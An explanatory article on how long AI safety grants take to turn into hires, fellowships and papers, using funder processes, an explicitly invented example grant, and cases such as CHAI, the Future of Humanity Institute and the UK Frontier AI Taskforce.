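# Delays between funding decisions, hires, fellowships and publications in AI safety

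## Why delays matter when dating the growth of AI safety

AI safety research studies how to keep capable AI systems from causing serious harm, whether because they pursue goals their makers did not intend, people misuse them, or nobody can correct or stop them any longer. Researchers disagree about what the field includes. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) sorted the papers of ten computer science conferences using a narrow definition, which covers work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Under this definition, 35% of the safety papers concern interpretability (working out what goes on inside a trained model), 19% concern red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and 18% concern training models to behave as intended. Wider definitions also include the reliability of narrow systems such as image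 classifiers.

Philanthropists funded much of the early work on AI safety and still fund a lot of the work today. The largest is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its AI fund lists 184 grants for 2025, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of the field's funders. The Long-Term Future Fund makes smaller grants, giving individuals and new projects between $5,000 and $200,000 each. Governments provide money through research agencies and national bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. AI companies employ their own safety researchers, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have also funded outside research, alongside several philanthropies, through the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*.

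*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) put total spending on AI safety at $1.75 million in 2014, almost all of it at two institutes, and at roughly $6.6 million in 2016. In 2025 a single research organisation, FAR.AI, secured commitments of more than $30 million, as it announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

The number of AI safety papers rose sharply in 2023. One possible explanation is that funders decided in 2021 and 2022 to pay for more research, and the results came out a year or two later. Another is that ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, may have persuaded researchers who already had positions to take up safety. Both explanations fit a rise in 2023, so choosing between them requires knowing how long each kind of response takes.

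Some explanations for the growth of AI safety have no particular starting date. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a literature review, shows publications increasing since 2016 and assumes that the spread of deep learning is part of the reason. AI research as a whole has also been growing. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) reports that the number of accepted papers at five leading conferences grew faster from 2022 onward, and that during the steepest growth, from 2023 to 2025, one year's increase exceeded the entire output of 2017. If safety had only kept its share of that total, the number of safety papers would have multiplied without anybody making a decision about safety. But in Silva's ten conferences, the total number of papers roughly tripled between 2020 and 2025 while safety papers rose 38-fold, so safety's share rose about 13-fold, which general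 growth doesn't explain.

### The chain and the dates it leaves behind

The path from funding to a published paper has seven stages: application, decision, disbursement, the start of a job or fellowship, research, preprint and reviewed publication. Most of these stages are dated in some record, but outsiders often cannot see it.

The application date is the least reliable of these dates, because many grants do not begin with an application. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, a grant usually starts when a staff member identifies a possible grantee and arranges a conversation. An investigation follows, and then a decision. The decision date is the day a funder decides internally to make a grant, before legal checks and payment. Coefficient Giving calls this stage "conditional approval", but more than 99.5% of the grants that reached it have been paid, and in most of the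 remaining cases the grantees themselves asked to cancel or postpone.

Outsiders normally see a different date, the award date, which is whatever date a grants database gives for a grant. What this date records varies. *Approval/Award/Accrual Dates*, Open Society Foundations' guide to its own records, distinguishes the day the last approver agrees to a grant, the day the foundation's signatory signs the agreement, and the day the grant enters the accounts. A grant approved in December and signed in January can therefore be assigned to either year, depending on which date is used.

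Disbursement, the transfer of the money, comes weeks or a few months after the decision. Coefficient Giving treats it as the point when work can begin. The public may learn of the grant even later. Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants* gives "a few months" as the typical wait for a database entry, and the funder sometimes waits to publish until the grantee has made its own announcement. Anyone who dates funding by public announcements will therefore date it too late, although the disclosure lag does not slow the research. FAR.AI, for example, secured $30 million in 2025 and announced it on 14 January 2026.

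Once funded, an organisation that already has the staff can start work immediately. One that needs new people must advertise, choose and wait for them to arrive, and a fellowship programme must wait for its next cohort. A staff page, cohort announcement or CV may show when someone started, but there is usually no public record of when the research itself took place.

Research often takes place in a later year than the grant that funded it. The Future of Life Institute, a charity, made the first large round of AI safety grants in 2015. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* counts money when the work happened, and so assumes that the grantees spent nothing in 2015, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and 32% later, partly because money takes several months to get through a university's bureaucracy. These are estimated shares of spending, not of papers, and the author warns that they will be wrong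 for individual grants. Counting the same money in the year of award would show a burst of research in 2015, when, on this estimate, none of the funded work had yet taken place.

Finished research has at least two dates. Researchers in this field commonly post a preprint, a version that has not been peer reviewed, on the public server arXiv. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a study of the growth of computer science, dates such papers by the year of their first version. The reviewed publication carries the date of its journal or conference, which can be much later. ICLR, a large machine learning conference, has its submission deadline in the calendar year before the conference, so papers for ICLR 2024 had to be submitted in 2023.

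Work does not always begin when funding arrives. Some grantees start earlier, for instance because they expect a renewal, and others hold the money for months before they begin.

### New people and redirected researchers

The field can grow through entry, when somebody funds, trains or hires new people who later publish. It can also grow through redirection, when researchers who already have posts switch to AI safety, with or without new money.

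These routes have different minimum delays. A researcher who changes topic already has a salary, equipment, colleagues and practice in writing papers, so the delay can be as short as one project. It can be even shorter if papers are classified by title and abstract alone, as Silva's were, because a researcher who starts describing nearly the same work in the language of safety is counted almost immediately. An entrant has to go through selection, and often training, before starting a first project, so the minimum delay is roughly the length of a project plus the time taken by everything before the first day at work.

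The COVID-19 pandemic gives an idea of how fast researchers can move to a new topic. *The rapid, massive growth of COVID-19 authors in the scientific literature* (Ioannidis, Salholz-Hillel and colleagues, 2021) counted 245,222 people who published on the disease for the first time in 2020. HIV/AIDS research never gained more than 17,968 new authors in a year. Everyone who wrote about COVID-19 in 2020 was new to it, so their earlier experience is more informative. By August 2021 the disease had drawn 720,801 authors, and half of them had published at least five full papers in their careers, so they were not people whom a funder had just trained. Among the authors, 28% published their COVID-19 work mainly in a specialty outside the three in which they had published most.

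This is probably close to the limit of what redirection can do. A pandemic is an emergency, and only 54% of the COVID-19 items were ordinary articles. Many of the others were letters, notes and editorials, which take far less time than an experiment. But the comparison shows that large numbers of established researchers can turn to a new subject and publish on it within a year, so a quick rise in papers doesn't have to be the result of a two-year funding pipeline.

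Grants and ChatGPT could each have led new researchers to enter AI safety and established ones to redirect their work. A funder can pay an established professor to change topic, and ChatGPT can inspire a student who applies for a fellowship in 2023 and publishes in 2024 or 2025. Evidence that established researchers wrote most of the new safety papers of 2023 would count against explaining the growth by fellowships and hiring, but it would not show whether grants had helped those researchers to switch.

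Even the route people took into the field is hard to identify from publication records, because a name that is new to a dataset may belong to a beginner or to someone with a long career elsewhere. Li and colleagues looked up the earlier publications of people who first appeared in arXiv's computer science sections between 2010 and 2024, and found that about three-quarters had published before. That figure is for computer science as a whole, and AI safety may well have a larger share of beginners because of its many training fellowships. Still, counting every new name in a safety dataset as a new researcher is likely to greatly overstate how many people entered the field as beginners.

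### One invented grant

A hypothetical small nonprofit wants to hire one researcher to study how language models represent false statements. The grant and its dates are made up, with intervals chosen to be unremarkable.

| Stage | Date | Months from decision | Who can see the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | 9 August 2021 | −2 | Funder and applicant |
| Decision | 18 October 2021 | 0 | Funder and applicant |
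| Disbursement | 29 November 2021 | 1 | Funder and applicant |
| Entry in the grants database | 14 February 2022 | 4 | Everyone |
| Researcher starts work | 1 August 2022 | 9 | Anyone who checks the staff page |
| Preprint | 15 May 2023 | 19 | Everyone |
| Publication at a conference | 12 December 2023 | 26 | Everyone |

The nonprofit advertises the job in January 2022 and makes an offer in April, but its chosen candidate has to finish a doctorate and cannot start until August. Filling the job takes eight of the nineteen months between the funding decision and the preprint, and the research takes another nine and a half. The six weeks the funder needs to send the money add little to the total.

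The researcher has been at work for four months when ChatGPT comes out. The paper is posted as a preprint on 15 May 2023 and counts towards that year's total, although the funding decision, the payment and the hire all came before ChatGPT's release. Suppose a university lecturer tries ChatGPT in December 2022, drops an old topic, starts a safety project in January and posts a preprint on the same day as the researcher. The two papers look the same in a count by publication date.

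Small changes to the story would change the paper's date. If the nonprofit had given the money to a researcher already on its staff, the same nine and a half months of work would have produced a preprint in September 2022. If the conference had rejected the paper, the authors could have sent it to another in the autumn of 2023 and published it in the spring of 2024. One decision in October 2021 can therefore lead to a paper dated 2022, 2023 or 2024, even if nobody is especially fast or slow.

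Dates are more useful for ruling out causes than for establishing them. A preprint from October 2022 can't have been prompted by ChatGPT's release, and a paper that appears in January 2022 is very unlikely to be the work of someone hired through a grant decided the month before. By the end of 2023, either the release or the grant could have led to a paper, and the paper's date alone can't show which did. Establishing the grant's effect also requires knowing what would have happened without it, since the nonprofit might have found the salary elsewhere. FAR.AI's funding commitments, for example, came from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, among others. When an organisation has several funders, its output follows several funding decisions made on different dates, and it may be impossible to tell which of them mattered.

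### What a response year refers to

A growth response is a rise in people or papers that an earlier event or decision causes. The statement that "the field responded in 2023" is incomplete without the starting date for measuring the delay and the kind of output counted as the response. In the invented case, the response falls in 2022 if one counts people at work and in 2023 if one counts preprints. The preprint comes two calendar years after the decision but only one after the database entry, which is when the public could first have known about the decision.

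Using calendar years also makes delays less precise. A lag of two years can mean barely more than twelve months (31 December 2021 to 1 January 2023) or almost thirty-six (1 January 2021 to 31 December 2023). Any comparison of annual grant totals with annual paper totals has this imprecision.

The choice of output date also affects real counts. Silva places the turning point for safety at the ten conferences between 2023 and 2024, when accepted safety papers rose from 160 to 580. ICLR is one of the ten, and its 2024 papers were submitted in 2023. Dating those papers by submission moves part of the jump back a year, though nobody did the work any earlier.

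## From application to payment

The funder in the invented case took two months to decide and another six weeks to pay. Both figures are plausible for a simple grant from a philanthropic funder, but some grantees receive their money two months after the first serious conversation and others wait most of a year. The wait is longer when one funder gives its money to another to distribute.

Any estimate of how quickly funders could have reacted to an event such as ChatGPT's release has to include the months they spend assessing applications. Everything before the funding decision can be ignored when measuring only the time from that decision to the papers it paid for.

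### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving divides its process into five stages. The first, "strong interest", covers the initial conversation and a short write-up for senior colleagues. This stage has no stated length, and the funder often skips it for applicants who came through an open call, for renewals not much larger than the previous grant, and for grants from small budgets that some senior staff control. The second, investigation, typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the grantee's time, or four to six months if the grant is complex or runs for several years. The third, conditional approval, is the internal decision and often takes one to two weeks. During the fourth, formal approval, the grants team collects details from the grantee, and an outside partner such as the Good Ventures Foundation does the legal checks and pays. The last stage is follow-up after payment.

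In 2024 the median time to payment was 22 days for US nonprofits and for individuals, 40 days for nonprofits in other countries, 50 days for US universities and 76 days for universities elsewhere. Coefficient Giving describes this time as measured from conditional approval in its text but from formal approval in its table, a difference of a week or two at most.

Adding up the stages gives a range of total times. The fast case is a US nonprofit with a simple request, and the slow case is a university outside the US requesting a complex multi-year grant.

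| Stage | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | 1 month | 6 months |
| Conditional approval | 1 week | 2 weeks |
| Approval to payment (2024 median) | 22 days | 76 days |
| Total | about 2 months | about 9 months |

In both cases, most of the time passes before the decision. Coefficient Giving pays three to eleven weeks after deciding. If it had opened an investigation the day after ChatGPT's release, by these totals it would have paid between late January and the end of August 2023.

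The process can take longer than nine months, because half of the universities outside the US waited longer than the median. An earlier version of the process page, from when the funder was still Open Philanthropy, gave the time for formal approval as typically around a month, and three to six months or more for especially complicated grants. A six-month investigation followed by a six-month approval would take a year. Open Philanthropy also told applicants to some of its open programmes that it could sometimes pay urgently, but generally not in under five business days.

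Legal checks explain much of the difference between countries. For a US nonprofit, funders usually only need to confirm its charity status in a tax database. A foreign nonprofit normally has to go through a compliance process unless it already holds a certificate that the funder can buy. The process commonly takes 45 to 90 days, according to Coefficient Giving's guidance for grantees. At least half of the foreign nonprofits were paid sooner than this in 2024, when the median was 40 days.

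Open calls follow a different timetable. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical AI safety research and expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months. Its *Request for Proposals* asked for a 300-word expression of interest, promised a reply within two weeks, and aimed for a decision within roughly two months of a full proposal. Someone who applied on the last day, 15 April, and needed two weeks to write the full proposal could expect a decision in mid-July. A US nonprofit would then have the money in early August and a foreign university in late September.

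The funder also kept the form open until 15 July, mainly for applicants it had asked to revise and resubmit, and warned that replies would be slower by then. If the same steps start in July, payment comes in November or late December, and even a short delay at a foreign university would push it into 2026. Payments from one call can therefore be spread over most of a year.

### Rolling applications and fixed rounds

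The Long-Term Future Fund used to run three rounds a year. With deadlines four months apart, an applicant whose plan was ready on a random day waited two months on average before assessment could begin. The fund removed that wait by switching to rolling applications under the chair who took over in February 2021.

From January 2022 to April 2023, the fund's median response time was 29 days. The mean over the fund's whole history up to April 2023 was 54 days. Later in 2023, one of its managers put the median at about a month and the mean at about two. A minority of very slow cases causes this gap. If nine applicants hear back after 29 days and a tenth after 279, for example, the median is 29 days and the mean is 54. Most applicants wait close to the median time, but anyone who uses the median to date a particular grant could be wrong by most of a year.

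These response times include rejections. The fund received 878 applications from March 2022 to March 2023 and funded 263 of them. It probably rejected obviously weak applications faster than it approved grants, so successful applicants may well have waited longer than the median for a decision, and then had to wait for payment.

In 2020 the fund had made 34 grants from 211 applications. The number of grants then rose almost eightfold, while the people assessing them mostly worked three to ten hours a week alongside other jobs. The November 2022 collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind the FTX Future Fund, increased applications and reduced the money in the field, which made each decision harder. During 2023 the managers also delayed decisions on some borderline applications in case more donations arrived. A funder's delays can grow when it expands this quickly, so the results of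 a boom year may arrive later, and over a longer period, than those of a quiet year.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grant rounds for the investor Jaan Tallinn and other donors, still sets deadlines. According to *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open*, applications for the second round of 2021 closed on 23 August, and the fund planned to distribute $8 million to $12 million at the end of November, 14 weeks later.

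The 2026 round was larger and had a slower timetable. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million. *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* gave a deadline of 22 April, and the fund planned to announce its recommendations throughout the autumn, roughly four to seven months later. The fund estimates that a round generally takes six to eight months from launch to the announcement of recommendations, with payment after that.

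The fund also approves Speculation Grants on a rolling basis. In 2026 only applicants who received one were guaranteed consideration in the main round. A successful organisation may therefore have had some money months before the larger recommendation, so dating its funding by the round would put the start of the work too late.

### Government programmes

The UK AI Security Institute planned short timetables for the two grant programmes it opened in 2025. Its Challenge Fund, launched on 5 March, offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project. The institute's *Grants* lists two to four weeks for shortlisting, typically another two for the full application, and up to four for a decision. The total is eight to ten weeks if the decision takes the full four, which is about the same as the Long-Term Future Fund's average.

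But the UK AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund pays monthly in arrears, once grantees have reported on their milestones, and considers paying in advance only in exceptional circumstances. *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund* says that grantees would originally have been paid only at the end of the project. The institute dropped that rule about three months after the launch to help with cash flow. For grants paid in arrears, the payment date can't be used to predict when research will start, because the research has to start first.

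The institute planned to decide on first-round applications to its other programme, the Alignment Project, eight to ten weeks after applications closed. The UK government's *The Alignment Project* gave the timetable: applications from 30 July to 10 September 2025, shortlisting by 17 September, full proposals by 15 October, and decisions between 5 and 19 November.

Ministers announced the awards on 20 February 2026, more than five months after the deadline and three months after the last planned decision date, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. High demand may partly explain the delay. The institute received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute might also have told applicants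 in November and saved the public announcement for the AI summit in India, where ministers made it, so the five months are an upper bound on the time to a decision. Dating these grants by the plan rather than the announcement would put them in 2025 instead of 2026.

Both announcements in February promised a second round for the summer. But the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expects to run other academic grants. A researcher who missed the September deadline therefore could not count on applying a year later.

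The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the main US government funder of basic research in computer science. According to *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), its call for AI safety proposals, NSF tries to tell applicants within six months whether it has declined or recommended their proposal. The six months start at the deadline or on receipt, whichever is later, and end when a division director acts on the recommendation. The administrative review and the award come afterwards, and anyone who hires based on a recommendation before an NSF grants officer has signed does so at their own risk.

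The NSF processed 78% of proposals within six months in the 2012 fiscal year, exceeding its goal of 70% (NSF, 2013). Reviews seem much slower in 2026. *NSF Is Making Fewer Grants, Threatening the Future of Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, 2026) quotes an official at one university whose proposals now spend an average of 207 days in review. For proposals that won awards, the wait was 395 days. One university is weak evidence for a national figure, but awards have fallen nationally. By 5 July, the NSF's computer science directorate had made 474 grants in the 2026 fiscal year, compared with an average of 838 by the same point in 2021 to 2024. Delays from 2021 or 2022 would therefore be a poor guide to when proposals from 2025 and 2026 will produce research.

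### When one funder pays another

Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists a $5 million award to the NSF in April 2023 for its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme. Good Ventures is one of the foundations that pay for the grants Coefficient Giving recommends. Open Philanthropy said at the time that the NSF would regrant the money to research projects. The NSF would choose the projects, and the two philanthropic partners could only observe the review.

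On that date nobody knew which researchers would get the money. The NSF had posted its call on 27 February, with a first deadline of 26 May. On 31 October 2023 it announced $10.9 million for 11 projects, according to a repost of its news item (NSF, 2023). The announcement came five months after the deadline and between six and seven months after the philanthropic award.

Arizona State University's part of *Safe Distributional-Reinforcement-Learning-Enabled Systems* has an official start date of 1 October 2023, four weeks before the announcement. Augusta University's part of *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* started on 1 December. So the delay from the philanthropic award to the start of a funded project was between five and eight months, not counting the time to hire students or run experiments.

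In 2024, direct grants to US universities took a median of 50 days from approval to payment. At that speed, the money could have reached a university by early June, so the NSF route seems to have added four to six months. But this comparison leaves out the time Open Philanthropy would have needed before the award date to find and investigate 11 projects, at one to three months each. With a regrant, the search for projects happens after the award date. A direct grant and a regrant with the same date in the database can therefore be at quite different stages, and a single average lag for both would be wrong.

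The programme had a second deadline on 16 January 2024. If the NSF met its six-month target, it would have decided on those proposals by mid-July 2024, about 15 months after the date given for the $5 million. The largest projects could last four years, so researchers funded in that round might still be working in 2028. There is no public record of how the NSF divided the philanthropic money between the rounds.

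Regranting further complicates comparisons between funding and papers. Adding the $5 million from Good Ventures to the NSF's own awards counts some of the same dollars twice. The subject of the research can also shift. Good Ventures files the grant under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", but several of the 11 projects concern robots, power systems or self-driving cars, and Silva's narrow definition of AI safety would probably exclude many of the resulting papers.

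### What a database date means

Good Ventures labels the dates in its database "Date of Award", which could mean the date of the decision, the signing or the payment. For example, the database lists a large grant in January 2021 to the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI), a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. Assuming 50 days between decision and payment, a January payment would mean the decision came between mid-November and mid-December 2020, while a January decision would mean the payment came between late February and late March 2021.

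If a funder makes decisions at an even pace through the year and its database gives payment dates, the share of grants dated to the year after the decision is the delay in days divided by 365. That share is 6% for a delay of 22 days, 14% for 50 days and 21% for 76 days. If grants are instead dated by when they became public, a disclosure lag of three months means that a quarter of them are assigned to the wrong year. These errors all make the lag from funding decision to publication look shorter.

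The database gives April as the award date for the $5 million to the NSF, but Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures must have agreed to the programme, at least in principle, by 27 February 2023, when the call for proposals named them as partners. The year in a grant's title can also mislead. Good Ventures lists a malaria vaccine grant with "2022" in its title but an award date of March 2023.

Databases also leave out the effective date of Coefficient Giving's grant agreements, which is by default the day the last party signs. Grantees can charge expenses to the grant from that date. An organisation with savings can therefore begin spending before the transfer arrives, but a new organisation with no money has to wait for the payment.

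Disclosure also depends on payment. Coefficient Giving prefers its grantees not to talk publicly about a grant before they have the money, and emails them after payment to confirm that the grant is now public. Some information remains missing even after this delay. Coefficient Giving groups some similar grants into one database entry, which can hide their individual dates. The Long-Term Future Fund no longer requires every grantee to accept public reporting, so some of its grants never appear.

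### Grants that last several years

The CHAI grant was for $11,955,246 over five years, as Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* records. Anyone who adds up grants by award date puts the whole sum in 2021 and nothing in the next four years. That is a fair record of when the funder made its decision, but a bad record of how much the centre had to spend. For predicting research output, it is better to spread the money over the life of the grant:

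money assigned to a year = total grant × (months of the grant in that year ÷ total months)

The 2021 grant renewed an earlier one. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* describes a grant of $5,555,550 over five years, awarded in August 2016 to launch the centre. If each grant is spread evenly from the month of its award, the 2016 grant comes to about $93,000 a month until July 2021 and the renewal to about $199,000 a month until December 2025.

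| Year | By award date ($ million) | Spread evenly ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5.56 | 0.46 |
| 2017 | 0 | 1.11 |
| 2018 | 0 | 1.11 |
| 2019 | 0 | 1.11 |
| 2020 | 0 | 1.11 |
| 2021 | 11.96 | 3.04 |
| 2022 | 0 | 2.39 |
| 2023 | 0 | 2.39 |
| 2024 | 0 | 2.39 |
| 2025 | 0 | 2.39 |

Counted by award date, CHAI's funding jumps from zero to $12 million in 2021 and then falls back to zero. Spread evenly over the years, it roughly doubles, from $1.1 million a year to $2.4 million, and stays there. Because the field's yearly totals depend on a few large grants, one entry like this can make funding appear to boom and crash when the researchers experienced neither. The choice of method also affects how CHAI's 2023 output is interpreted, since the award-date series shows no funding that year, while the even spread shows $2.4 million available from this grant.

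The $3 million peak in 2021 may be an artifact of counting both grants from their award dates, which makes the old grant and the renewal overlap for seven months. If the renewal took effect when the old grant ran out in August 2021, the 2021 total falls to $1.6 million and $1.4 million moves into 2026. The effective date in the grant agreement would settle this, but the database includes only the award date.

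The amount is also uncertain. Good Ventures updated it in April 2024, so a 2022 copy of the database will have a different figure. If the update was a top-up, the extra money was not available in 2021, and both the award-date series and the even spread count some or all of it too early.

Some of Coefficient Giving's agreements have no end date and let grantees spend until the money runs out, so anyone spreading the amounts over time has to guess the duration. Grantees can also ask for more time. OpenAI aims to pay its research grantees within a month of preliminary approval, but it pays some multi-year grants in yearly instalments after a light review of progress. A data series based on payments would spread those grants over the years without any calculation, while one based on awards would still count the full amount in the first year.

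Renewals also affect how much growth a grant can explain. Much of the 2021 grant replaced money that CHAI was already receiving, and only about $1.3 million a year was additional. Any growth in the centre's output after 2021 is best compared with that increase, because the rest of the grant paid to keep the centre at its existing size. That money could still have affected the number of papers, since the centre might have shrunk without the renewal.

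An even spread assumes that CHAI could use the larger budget from the first month. Good Ventures expected the money to expand the centre's research and student training, and both take time to expand. Spending probably started below the average and rose later, as the estimates for the 2015 Future of Life Institute grants also assume. If so, the even spread puts too much money in 2021 and too little in 2023 and 2024.

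## From payment to people at work

A grantee can have the money for months before research starts, because it still has to find someone to do the work. The delay depends mainly on whether the researcher already works there and, if not, on what kind of employer is hiring.

| Who does the work | Steps between payment and research |
|---|---|
| A researcher already in post | None, unless earlier money has to run out first |
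| A recruit to an existing organisation | Advert, selection, notice period, sometimes a visa, learning the work |
| Staff of a new organisation | Finding a leader, setting up payroll and contracts, then every step of an ordinary hire |
| A recruit to a university post tied to the academic year | Waiting for the yearly deadline, selection, waiting for the year to begin |

Some of these steps can overlap with the funder's own steps. An employer that is confident of getting a grant can advertise the job before the money arrives. Learning the work is the hardest step to put dates on, because a newcomer who spends three months reading is listed on the staff page throughout.

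### A researcher already in post

AI Impacts is a small project that studies when and how advanced AI might arrive. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, its co-founder Grace (2015) announced two grants on 4 July 2015. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford gave $8,700 for work until September 2015. The Future of Life Institute gave $49,310 for the following year, as part of its 2015 grant round. Together the grants paid for one part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left over for workshops and the website.

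Nobody had to advertise a job or move house, and the work never stopped, but the larger grant was not due to pay for any research until about two months after the award because the Oxford money was to be used first. Grants to people already in post may often start after older grants in this way. Measured from the award date, this gap looks like a delay, although the researcher is working throughout.

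Much of the grant year went to work already under way. The project summary in *AI Researcher Katja Grace* (Kumar, 2016) describes two current studies, one comparing the brain with supercomputers and the other collecting cases of abrupt technological progress. Grace planned to continue both and start several new projects. By 12 May 2016, eight months into the grant year, AI Impacts was preparing a survey of AI researchers. Grace and two colleagues finished it in 2016 and expected to publish it in 2017, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016*. So even a grant with no hiring delay can come two calendar years before a paper it helped pay for.

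This grant would not show up in a count of people entering the field. It may still have mattered a good deal, since Grace wrote that AI Impacts no longer urgently needed support.

### A recruit to an existing institute

The Future of Humanity Institute was a grantee in the 2015 round. On 1 July 2015 the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) announced £1 million for a joint Oxford-Cambridge centre, which became the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* (2015) gives the amount as $1.5 million.

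The university's announcement mentioned open positions for computer scientists and policy analysts. But *The Future of Humanity Institute Is Hiring!* (Conn, 2015) advertised three named posts at the new centre on 8 December, more than five months after the award. Applications closed on 6 January 2016, so even if the posts had been advertised elsewhere earlier, the institute could not have completed that competition until 27 weeks after the award.

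There is no public explanation for the wait. The advert included a fourth post, on a European Research Council programme, with the same deadline, so the institute may have held back the other three to run one competition for all four. That would be sensible for a small institute, and it would mean that part of the delay was unrelated to the grant.

In 2016 the institute hired Miles Brundage as the centre's policy research fellow. According to ASU News' *ASU student explores new frontiers of artificial intelligence, responsible innovation through collaboration* (2017), the offer came just after Brundage had defended a dissertation proposal. Brundage took the job while still a doctoral student, expecting to graduate in autumn 2017. Waiting for the degree, as the recruit in the invented case did, would probably have delayed the centre by another year. By the end of 2016 Brundage had built a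 game-theoretic model of openness in AI and was helping to organise a workshop on "bad actors and AI" for February 2017, about 19 months after the award.

The institute also wanted a technical fellow, and it encouraged people with a strong background in machine learning or mathematics to apply even if they had never worked on AI safety, provided they were willing to switch. An established researcher who switches this way skips the years of basic training but still has to go through selection, serve a notice period and then learn a new subject.

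Meanwhile, the institute's existing staff kept publishing. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom*, lists three pieces of work under the centre's grant: a paper by Bostrom on openness in AI development, a draft by Toby Ord on lessons from the atomic bomb, and *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Stuart Armstrong and others. All three are dated April 2016, nine months after the award and three months after the job applications closed. The lag between funding and publication would be much shorter if measured by this list than by the new fellows' first papers.

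The list probably overstates the grant's role, though. Armstrong held a fellowship in the Alexander Tamas Initiative, which is named after another donor, and had a co-author at Google DeepMind. The paper fits the centre's subject, but the grant may have had little effect on when it was published.

The number of hires also overstates growth when people leave. The institute grew by a third in 2016, to around 24 people including associates and support staff. Three people left that year, and Jan Leike, one of the new researchers, soon moved to DeepMind while remaining an associate. Some of the money a funder gives for expansion therefore pays for replacements.

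### Posts tied to the academic year

Research fellows can usually start in any month, but doctoral students and many lecturers cannot, so the date the money arrives makes a large difference for them.

Suppose a department takes applications until 15 December for places that begin the following 1 October. A professor whose grant arrives just before the deadline waits nine and a half months for a recruit to start. If the grant arrives just after the deadline, the professor has to recruit in the next round, and the wait is twenty-one and a half months. For grants that arrive evenly through the year, the average wait before the recruit can begin research is fifteen and a half months.

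Professors can get round this by admitting a student in the hope of winning a grant, or by moving a student they already supervise onto the new project. The Arizona State University project in the National Science Foundation's safety programme officially started on 1 October 2023, too late to recruit a student for that autumn. An existing student could have started at once, while a new one on the usual university timetable would have arrived around August or September 2024.

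### A new organisation

New organisations have more to do before they can hire. The Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) reported on 4 December that the Leverhulme Trust had given £10 million for a centre on the future of intelligence, based at Cambridge. On 30 September 2016, almost ten months later, Kumar's page on the Oxford centre still described Cambridge as "working to set up" the new one. That entry may have been a few months old by then, but the set-up still took a good part of the year.

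The UK's Frontier AI Taskforce is much better documented, because its chair published regular progress reports with staff numbers. The government set it up in 2023 to test the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities. It became the AI Safety Institute that November and took its present name, the AI Security Institute, in February 2025.

The UK Government announced the funding in *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* on 24 April 2023, when the Taskforce still had no chair. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair in June. At that time, the department that housed the Taskforce employed one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join in April. Hiring for the Taskforce began in July.

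| Date | Months since the funding announcement | Research staff | Work made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 2 | 1 researcher with 3 years' experience | None |
| 7 September 2023 | 4½ | 50 years' combined experience | None |
| 30 October 2023 | 6 | 150 years' combined experience | Demonstrations at a summit two days later |
| 5 February 2024 | 9½ | 23 technical researchers, 168 years' combined experience | Written summaries of some demonstrations, four days later |
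| 20 May 2024 | 13 | More than 30 technical researchers | First technical post with evaluation results |

The Taskforce measured its early progress by its researchers' total years of experience, which makes headcount hard to follow. In February 2024 the average was a little over seven years per researcher. At that average, the 50 years counted in September 2023 would mean about seven people, and one senior recruit could noticeably raise the total.

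The Frontier AI Taskforce grew this quickly partly by borrowing people. Its *First progress report* (2023) names Yarin Gal, who kept an Oxford professorship, as research director and describes two people on secondment from a nonprofit. David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge, was also helping to plan the research. Outside organisations did some of the work under partnerships, and there were 11 of these by the end of October. People on loan can start without resigning from their existing jobs, but they also return to them. Hogarth's *Third progress report* (2024) records that Krueger was returning to academic work after six months, and that Rumman Chowdhury, whose recruitment the Taskforce had announced in October, would collaborate in other ways.

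Many of the others came from elsewhere in AI safety. The Frontier AI Taskforce reported that by September its team included people with experience at Microsoft, DeepMind and three safety organisations: CHAI, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. When a safety researcher leaves one of these employers for the Taskforce, the field grows only if the old employer finds a replacement, which means another round of adverts and notice periods. Adding up each organisation's hires would therefore overstate the field's growth.

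The first public work came quickly, at the summit in November 2023. It combined research by outside partners with work done inside government. The AI Safety Institute (2024) later explained that it was meant to show policymakers the state of the field and "not to present robust evaluations research". The institute published its first technical post on evaluations on 20 May 2024, based on tests it had run in April, according to *Our fourth progress report* (AI Safety Institute, 2024). The post covered five models under colour code names (Tech.eu, *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results*, 2024), so readers could not tell which products had done badly. In November 2024, 19 months after the funding announcement, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a full technical report on a named model, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

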